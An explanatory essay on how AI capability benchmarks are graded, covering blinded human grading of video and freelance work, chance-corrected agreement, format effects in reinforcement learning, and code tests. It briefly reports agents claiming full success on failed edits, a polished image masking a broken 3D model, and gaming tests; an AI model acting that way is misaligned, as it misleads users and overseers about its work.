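Blinded graders can still skim. Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026), in *TIMELINE-BENCH*, made skimming harder in a test of video editing. They gave 56 assignments to 16 AI agents, each a model combined with software that lets it use tools and run programs. The agents turned raw footage into finished videos, and 43 professional editors compared 863 of the videos with a reference edit of the same material. Three editors judged each pair. The answer buttons stayed locked until both videos had played to the end at normal speed with sound, and editors couldn't skip ahead during the first viewing.

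The editors preferred the reference version in 83.5% of judgments and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no preference in the rest. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with added editing advice, won or tied 24.4% of the time. The lock guarantees that a video has played, but not that the editor paid attention. Its effect on the verdicts is unknown because no group of editors judged the same pairs without it.

The editors saw one line about each video's audience and purpose, but not the client's brief or the agent's closing message. Leaving out the message was sensible because agents claimed full success in 93% of runs, including 95.5% of the edits that failed a test. Their claims would have made the editors more confident without helping them judge the edits.

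Automatic tests, a few of which used AI judges, separately checked requirements such as the video's length, the lines someone had to speak and the order of scenes. About 77% of runs passed all the tests, but the average agent won or tied only 16.5% of the editors' judgments. A single combined grade would have hidden this difference between meeting the client's requirements and making a good video. Similarly, code can pass its tests and still fail a human review.

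In a commercial, pace and choice of shots are much of what the client is paying for. Adjusting a score for them because they might look like presentation would remove part of the capability that the test is meant to measure. The agents' versions fell short partly on qualities of this kind. Of the 1,101 notes in which editors explained a preference for the reference version, 95% mentioned one of its strengths, such as polish, choice of shots or graphics, while only 44% mentioned a problem in the agent's version.

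The blinding in this study was also imperfect, because every pair for an assignment contained the same reference edit. With 43 editors and 56 assignments, at most 2,408 judgments could have been an editor's first on an assignment, but there were 2,589. So in at least 181 cases, the editor had already seen the reference edit next to a different edit and might have recognized it. The agents' edits also shared traits that an editor who judged dozens of pairs could have learned to spot, such as changing shots only 0.72 times as often as the reference edits did.

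### The Remote Labor Index is not blinded

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do a freelancer's whole project, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, half of which had taken more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority says yes.

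These evaluators know which version is human because the professional's work is named as the reference. Their training also covers common AI mistakes, such as nonsensical text in images. This could make them harsher than a client who didn't know where the work came from, but it could also help them find flaws that a client would discover only later. To keep the comparison fair, they are trained to forgive minor flaws in the AI's version if the professional's has similar ones.

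In October 2025, graders' knowing who had produced a deliverable probably made little difference, because the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and many failures were obvious. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues checked accepted work more thoroughly than rejected work. They reviewed every success, but two of them looked for wrongly rejected work in a sample of only 50 pairs. They found none, but calculated that the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. That is large compared with the score of 2.5%, because the true score could then be roughly 8%.

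Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the index appeared.

More attractive files alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. A deliverable that barely meets the professional's standard counts as much as one that far exceeds it, so extra polish on good work doesn't raise the score, although polish that hides a fault still can.

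Better models may not explain the whole rise since 2025, though. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. In 2025, some of the agents had a default limit of one hour. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run. These changes show more fully what the models can do, but they make the rise a poor measure of improvement in the models alone.

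As AI work gets closer to the professional standard, its flaws become harder to see. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. The picture alone could have fooled even a blinded grader, but opening the 3D file reveals the model's flaws.

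The center also built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, which had an overall automation rate of 3.3%, and then tested it on two newer ones. Human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.90.

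The center's explanation is that the judge can't use professional software well enough to inspect the work properly. If so, newer models may have improved more in the qualities such a judge can detect than in those a client needs, and a judge tuned on older work will exaggerate their progress.

An automation rate also depends on the standard the work has to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's capabilities index.

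### Choices in the design

Researchers can require a minimum reading or viewing time, as Gupta and colleagues did, but the evidence that this helps is thin. The earlier experiments found no consistent link between slower judgments and better ones. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average and were told to stop early if they found a critical flaw. That was reasonable when flaws were obvious, but Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as the work improves. The fake bathroom picture suggests that requiring graders to open particular files may be more useful than requiring a minimum time.

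Scoring accuracy and appearance separately would show whether a model won on one or both. Asking the same person for both scores may not be enough, since Wu and Aji found no significant improvement when crowd workers scored accuracy separately. In the video study, automatic tests checked the requirements and people judged the result as a whole. When evaluators compare two AI agents for the Remote Labor Index, they record which is closer to completing the project and which produced higher-quality work. Quality decides the comparison only if both agents succeeded, so a failed project can't beat a successful one by looking better.

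Detailed checklists can also miss problems. Mazeika and colleagues gave up on them after early trials because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

Putting all the work into the same format before grading would remove many differences in appearance and some clues about who or what produced it. GDPval deliberately kept the original formatting. The improvement in GPT-5's score is indirect evidence that it helps to at least repair technical damage before grading, but the experiment changed too many things to show the effect of a common format. For plain reports, experts could grade both the original and a reformatted version, and the difference in scores would estimate how much formatting contributed. This wouldn't work for slides or video, where the layout is part of the product.

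Planting errors in work shows what its graders overlook, as it did in Wu and Aji's experiment. Gupta and colleagues planted errors in some videos by muting the sound, blacking out openings, reordering sections and freezing the picture, but they did this to test their software, not the editors. A GDPval-style study could put a wrong total into an otherwise excellent spreadsheet and count how many accountants notice. If most miss it, their preference for a well-presented spreadsheet is weak evidence that its figures are right.

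### How to read an agreement figure

All three projects report how well their graders agreed, but the figures aren't directly comparable.

| | GDPval | Video editing | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders know which version is human | No, though style may reveal it | No, though style may reveal it | Yes |
| Time spent | Over an hour on average | Both videos in full | 11.4 minutes on average |
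| Reported agreement | 71% | 0.10 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 94.4% |

GDPval records a verdict g of 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is then

$$\text{agreement} = \text{average of } \big(1 - |g_1 - g_2|\big)$$

Experts can agree often without recognizing the same qualities in the work. Suppose that two graders ignore the work, never call a tie and each pick the model's version with probability w. They will agree by chance with probability

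$$w^2 + (1-w)^2$$

If two graders each favored a model independently at its overall win rate, they would agree 50% of the time about a model that wins half its comparisons, and 78% of the time about GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its GDPval comparisons. Graders therefore tend to agree about a weak model by chance alone, and GDPval's experts did agree most about the weakest models.

The 94.4% agreement rate for the Remote Labor Index is even less informative. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time, and the actual success rates in 2025 were between 0.8% and 2.5%. The evaluators may have been careful, but this figure can't show that they would accept the same projects. When they compared two AI agents, where either could win, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among three answers. They preferred opposite agents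 in only 5.9% of these comparisons.

The video study measured the editors' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The value was 0.10, so the editors agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. Without the correction, they would have looked much more consistent. Two people who ignored the videos and voted at random in the study's overall proportions would score 76% by GDPval's formula, which is higher than GDPval's experts scored.

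Correcting for chance also makes GDPval's automated grader look worse. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that five-point gap means the grader's margin over chance is about a quarter smaller than the experts'. The grader also did worse when grading the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favor their own answers.

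Weak agreement on single pieces of work doesn't make an average useless. Gupta and colleagues estimated how closely the agents' win-or-tie rates would correlate if a new set of editors judged the same videos. With one editor per pair, this correlation, called reliability, would be 0.63. A standard formula gives the reliability with n editors per pair:

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1 + (n-1)\,r_1}$$

Three editors bring it to 0.84, and six would bring it to 0.91. The editors' individual quirks partly cancel out, so the study can separate strong agents from weak ones even though it doesn't reliably show which of two videos is better. As with the attorneys, a taste that most editors share, such as a liking for lively graphics, doesn't cancel out.

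## Tasks with checkable answers

Headings and a confident tone don't affect a program that compares a model's final answer with a known solution. This avoids the problem of tastes that graders share, which averaging over many graders can't remove. But presentation can still matter when the program extracts the answer, because a model can gain points just by putting its answers where the program is set to read them.

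### Splitting a score in two

If the program never credits a wrong answer, a model's score is the product of two shares:

$$\text{measured score} = \text{share correct} \times \text{share of correct answers the program finds}$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the program finds 70% of those correct answers. The score is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. After training, the model answers 63% correctly and the program finds 98% of the correct answers, so the score is 61.7%. The score has risen by 19.7 points, although the share of questions the model answers correctly has risen by only 3 points.

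With correctness held at 60%, raising the share of answers found from 70% to 98% adds 0.60 × 0.28 = 16.8 points. Raising correctness to 63% then adds 0.03 × 0.98 = 2.9 points, so about 85% of the gain comes from format.

Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives 17.6 points for format and 2.1 for correctness, so the split depends partly on the order chosen, but the three-point rise in correctness does not. To measure that rise, researchers have to keep the models' answers and regrade them using a more tolerant program or a careful reader.

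*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related formula on mathematics problems. The strict grader required a correct answer inside special tags, while the lenient grader also accepted correct answers without them. The paper predicted the strict score by multiplying the lenient score by the share of all answers, right or wrong, that had the tags. In all six conditions, the prediction was within 2.5 percentage points of the actual strict score. It was least accurate for the untrained model, whose strict score was 5.0% rather than the predicted 2.5%, probably because the model used the tags more often when it was right.

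### Rewarding only the format

Much of the evidence on format comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works like RLHF, except that a program marks answers right or wrong in place of a reward model, so the reward does not depend on whether a reader likes the answer.

In 2025, several groups replaced the reward for a correct answer with a much weaker one and still saw large gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. It initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They gave a format reward to any answer that used a typesetting command to box its result, whether or not the result was correct.

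| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The format reward produced almost half the gain of the reward for correctness. Random rewards produced a larger gain than the format reward, though they don't depend on whether an answer is correct or boxed. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a limit on how far each training step can change the probability of a piece of text. Clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This model often reasoned by writing Python code, which it could not run, and training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing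 such code from 65% to over 90%.

Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without code 28.0%. If the model had used code for every problem at the same accuracy, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. So the switch to code can explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

Rewarding a model only for its answer format can also lead it to give more correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model. Rewarding only a readable answer raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.0%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 73.6%. An AI judge that looked for the correct result anywhere in the text found it in 35.8% of the untrained model's answers, almost the same as the 36.0% that the grading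 program marked correct. The program had therefore missed very few correct answers, so the model must have been stating many more of them after format training.

Wang and colleagues point to a likely reason. About 40% of the untrained model's answers ended in repetition, which can keep a model from stating a result, so rewarding a boxed answer also rewards reaching the end of the problem.

Much of this improvement did not require training. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 59.0%. It raised the larger model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on the same example. Format training helps people who use the model without a worked example, but the higher score is weak evidence that the model has learned new mathematics.

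The effect also depends heavily on the model. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, compared the two kinds of reward on six models, with these MATH-500 scores:

| Starting model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 32.4% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
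| A Llama 3.1 8B variant | 31.0% | 59.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 1.0% | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral 7B (from Mistral) | 51.4% | 52.0% | 61.8% |

For the 7B Qwen model, the two rewards produced nearly the same results for about the first 15 training steps, when most of the total improvement occurred. The format-only run then leveled off. Mathstral gained ten points from the correctness reward and almost nothing from the format reward, so its improvement is much harder to attribute to format.

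Models already tuned to follow instructions should have less to gain from learning a format. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six such models, and a format reward raised their MATH-500 scores by only 0.3 to 3.9 points. One model gained more on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, rising from 22.5% to 34.0%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the grading program probably couldn't read many of this model's original answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the format reward as a control for their own new method. Only gains beyond such a control are evidence that a method teaches more than format.

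### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks too large if researchers underestimate the starting model. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below the official figure or the result of a standardized test. Some trained models scored lower than the starting model did when it was tested properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest causes such as prompts that didn't explain the answer format, programs that misread answers, limits on answer length and poorly chosen temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

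*Spurious Rewards* reported a score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for the untrained 7B model, but the model scored about 64% in a standardized test. After training on random rewards, it scored 70.8%. Its gain is about 7 points when measured from 64%, instead of 21.

That subtraction uses scores from two different test set-ups. A better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, and if it raised both scores equally, the gain would still be 21 points. An equal rise is unlikely if the problem was format, since a better reading program would help less with a model that already boxes its answers. Settling this would require testing both models in the same way, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score.

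Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this kind of retesting on models that were already public in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran the models with the same software and hardware and repeated each test with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. On small tests, changing the seed alone could move a score by 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024, a popular competition test, has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

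Under these conditions, reinforcement learning added little or nothing to models that had already learned from the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It helped untuned models such as Qwen2.5-Math more, though they often still performed worse than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the trained models, kept its gains consistently. Training on worked solutions instead of rewards also gave stable gains. Overall, Hochlehnert and colleagues found gains, but smaller ones than the original papers had reported.

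Their retest also found that models trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the newer AIME 2025, a problem that better answer extraction can't fix. This is possibly because older test problems had leaked into the models' pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of the text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the strange results with random rewards to such leaks, and reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems that could not have leaked. The review considers the question still open because other studies point to clipping or the strength of the starting model, and each study used different prompts and models.

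### The same answer in a new box

Researchers often test a model trained on mathematics in other subjects and take a higher score there as a sign that the training improved its general reasoning. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of such a gain could come from answer extraction. Without any new training, the method scores a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning with an existing extraction program, then again with a new one. The new program treats both versions of the model alike and accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

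One question asks for Anna's average speed over a 100-meter run. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version also chooses B but puts the letter in a box. A program that reads only boxed answers therefore marks only the trained version correct.

That question comes from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Lyu used 500 of its questions and scored the same two sets of answers with several programs:

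| Where the program looks for an answer | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in a box (two programs) | +30.6 |
| In a box or a clear statement in the text (Lyu's program) | +9.8 |
| In a box first, then for letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Only on a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even the 9.8-point gap is probably too large, because Lyu's program missed some of the untrained model's answers, such as when it wrote out a full option on its own line. When AI readers checked a sample of 80 questions, they found both models right 90% of the time.

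The study's main figure is that 82% of the gain in such tests was a gain in format. It combines 46 comparisons. Each comparison takes one model before and after training, one of three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics (MMLU, MMLU-Pro or ARC-Challenge), one of two prompts and one existing program. The models are four trained versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. For each comparison, the reported gain is what the existing program measures, and the format gain is the part that disappears under Lyu's program. The pooled figure divides one total by the other:

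$$\text{format share} = \frac{\text{sum of format gains}}{\text{sum of reported gains}} = \frac{849.2}{1032.8} = 82\%$$

The existing programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points, while Lyu's program measured an average of 4.0. Comparisons with large reported gains count for more in the total. The 46 comparisons are also far from independent, because they come from only 20 combinations of models, test and prompt, and several programs scored the same text.

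Lyu included only comparisons that reported a clear gain and whose answers the new program could usually read. Adding every readable comparison with any reported change, up or down, lowers the share of the gain due to format to 75%. Replacing Lyu's program with AI readers that weren't told which model had written each answer gives 77%. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt gives 79%, because the untrained models then box more of their answers.

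The choice of existing program matters more. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two programs that read only boxes, but 56% for one that also reads letters in the text. Nearly all of the total reported gain came from programs that look in the box first, and Lyu, not the models' developers, applied those programs to these tests. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how much the developers overstated their results. They used a script based on the program that also reads letters, and Lyu didn't reproduce their evaluation. The problem could still arise elsewhere, since at least 13 of 17 published results of this kind in recent model releases came from programs that read answers out of generated text.

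The result also doesn't hold for every model. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a different method, the format share was 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. The untrained version already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, so it had little left to learn about format. Lyu tested only one larger model and so can't tell whether size, training method or the starting model caused the difference.

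The study also does not show that gains in mathematics are an illusion. On the open-ended mathematics tests, both the untrained and the trained models boxed 96 to 97% of their readable answers, so format accounted for almost none of the gain when programs scored only boxed answers. This fits the AI judge's finding in the one-example study. A format problem can therefore be absent from the subject a model trained on but appear when researchers test whether its skills transfer.

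Deciding what counts as format can be hard, as a pilot with another prompt shows. The pilot attributed only 31% of the gain to format for one of the same models on MMLU. Under that prompt, the untrained model stated no readable answer in 45% of its outputs. Training made the model state an answer more often, which Lyu's method counts as a real gain. It is a real gain for someone who needs an answer, but when both models answered, the trained one was barely more accurate (56.7% versus 55.8%).

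### What longer training adds

Du and colleagues followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through training on mathematics. In a short run, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The share of answers with the required tags rose from 9% to 53%.

They then found that training had mostly strengthened signals inside the model linked to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical markup. Adding those signals to the untrained model raised its strict score to 19.2%. This is good evidence that the short training run had mostly taught the model how to lay out its answers.

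Longer training helped more. Progress had seemed to stop during the short run because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was shrinking. Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, and the lenient score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in the same test. Because the lenient grader ignored the tags, learning to use them can't explain this increase.

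The strict score also reached 40.8%, up from 5.0%. By the method in the worked example, most of that 35.8-point gain (25.0 points) comes from format, and the other 10.8 points come from correctness. The model therefore solved about a third more problems than before. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, on which correct answers would have risen from 36 to 49. With so few problems, the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

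Du and colleagues also tested whether the model could already solve the newly solved problems before training. Using a related mathematics model, they picked 29 problems that the untrained version got wrong and the trained version got right. The untrained version solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Training had therefore made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. That is still a gain in correctness, since a user who asks once is more likely to get the right answer. The experiment can't show what much longer training does to a larger model.

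### What tests of code leave out

Software tests run a program and check what it does, so graders don't have to extract an answer from the model's response. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding that OpenAI created in 2024, uses 500 real problem reports from public software projects. The model changes the project's code and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, would accept AI-written code changes that pass automated tests. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026). The reviews were blind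 and included human-written changes as a baseline. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

A reviewer can reject working code because it is badly written, and reviewers' standards may partly reflect taste. But according to daily.dev's summary of the study, some changes broke other parts of the project, and some failed to fix the original problem. Tests can miss such failures because they check only the cases that someone thought to write down.

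The formula for a measured score then needs a second term for unacceptable work that passes:

$$\text{score} = c \times f + (1 - c) \times a$$

In this formula, c is the share of changes that are acceptable, f is the share of acceptable changes that pass, and a is the share of unacceptable changes that pass. If 30% of a model's changes are acceptable and all of them pass, and 43% of the unacceptable ones also pass, the model scores 60%, but a maintainer would reject half of the changes that passed.

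Test scores may also overstate the rate of progress. METR found some evidence that code quality, as judged by maintainers, improved more slowly than the scores, although this result is less certain than the main one. The code came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the rejection rates may not apply to current models. METR also cautions against treating the result as a fundamental limit on capability, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human programmers normally do.

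Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests in the original SWE-bench that rejected correct fixes because they checked for one solution or for behavior not mentioned in the problem report. Some also failed because of the operating system or Python version. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 problems in 2024 to remove such cases, but its *Separating signal from noise* describes similar cases in the resulting SWE-bench Verified. The tests came from real projects, where programmers wrote them to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

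A score on such a test can therefore be too high or too low. A model might even gain points by learning to guess the function names that the tests expect. These scoring errors don't depend on how attractive the code looks, but they mean that passing the tests isn't the same as solving the problem.

### FrontierMath and formal proofs

The most convincing evidence of progress comes from problems so hard that presentation could explain very little of the gain. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, the best score on a revised version had reached 97.6%.

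The formula shows that answer extraction could explain little of this rise. If the program had missed half of the correct answers in 2025, the best model would actually have solved 10% of the problems. For format to explain the whole rise, that model would have had to solve nearly all of them while the program missed about 95% of its correct answers. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the test was revised, and more computing time or better tools may have helped the newer model. Unlike better-looking answers, these differences could change how many problems a model solves.

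With a formal proof, a computer checks the whole argument, not only the result. In a language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier steps or accepted axioms by fixed rules, so confident wording can't make up for a missing step. If the theorem was an open problem, the model also had no published proof to memorize.

A proof's length and elegance don't affect whether it passes a computer check. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, because the computer checks only the statement it receives. If a mathematician guided the model, the proof is evidence of what the two can do together, not of what the model can do alone. A single success also isn't enough to estimate a success rate.
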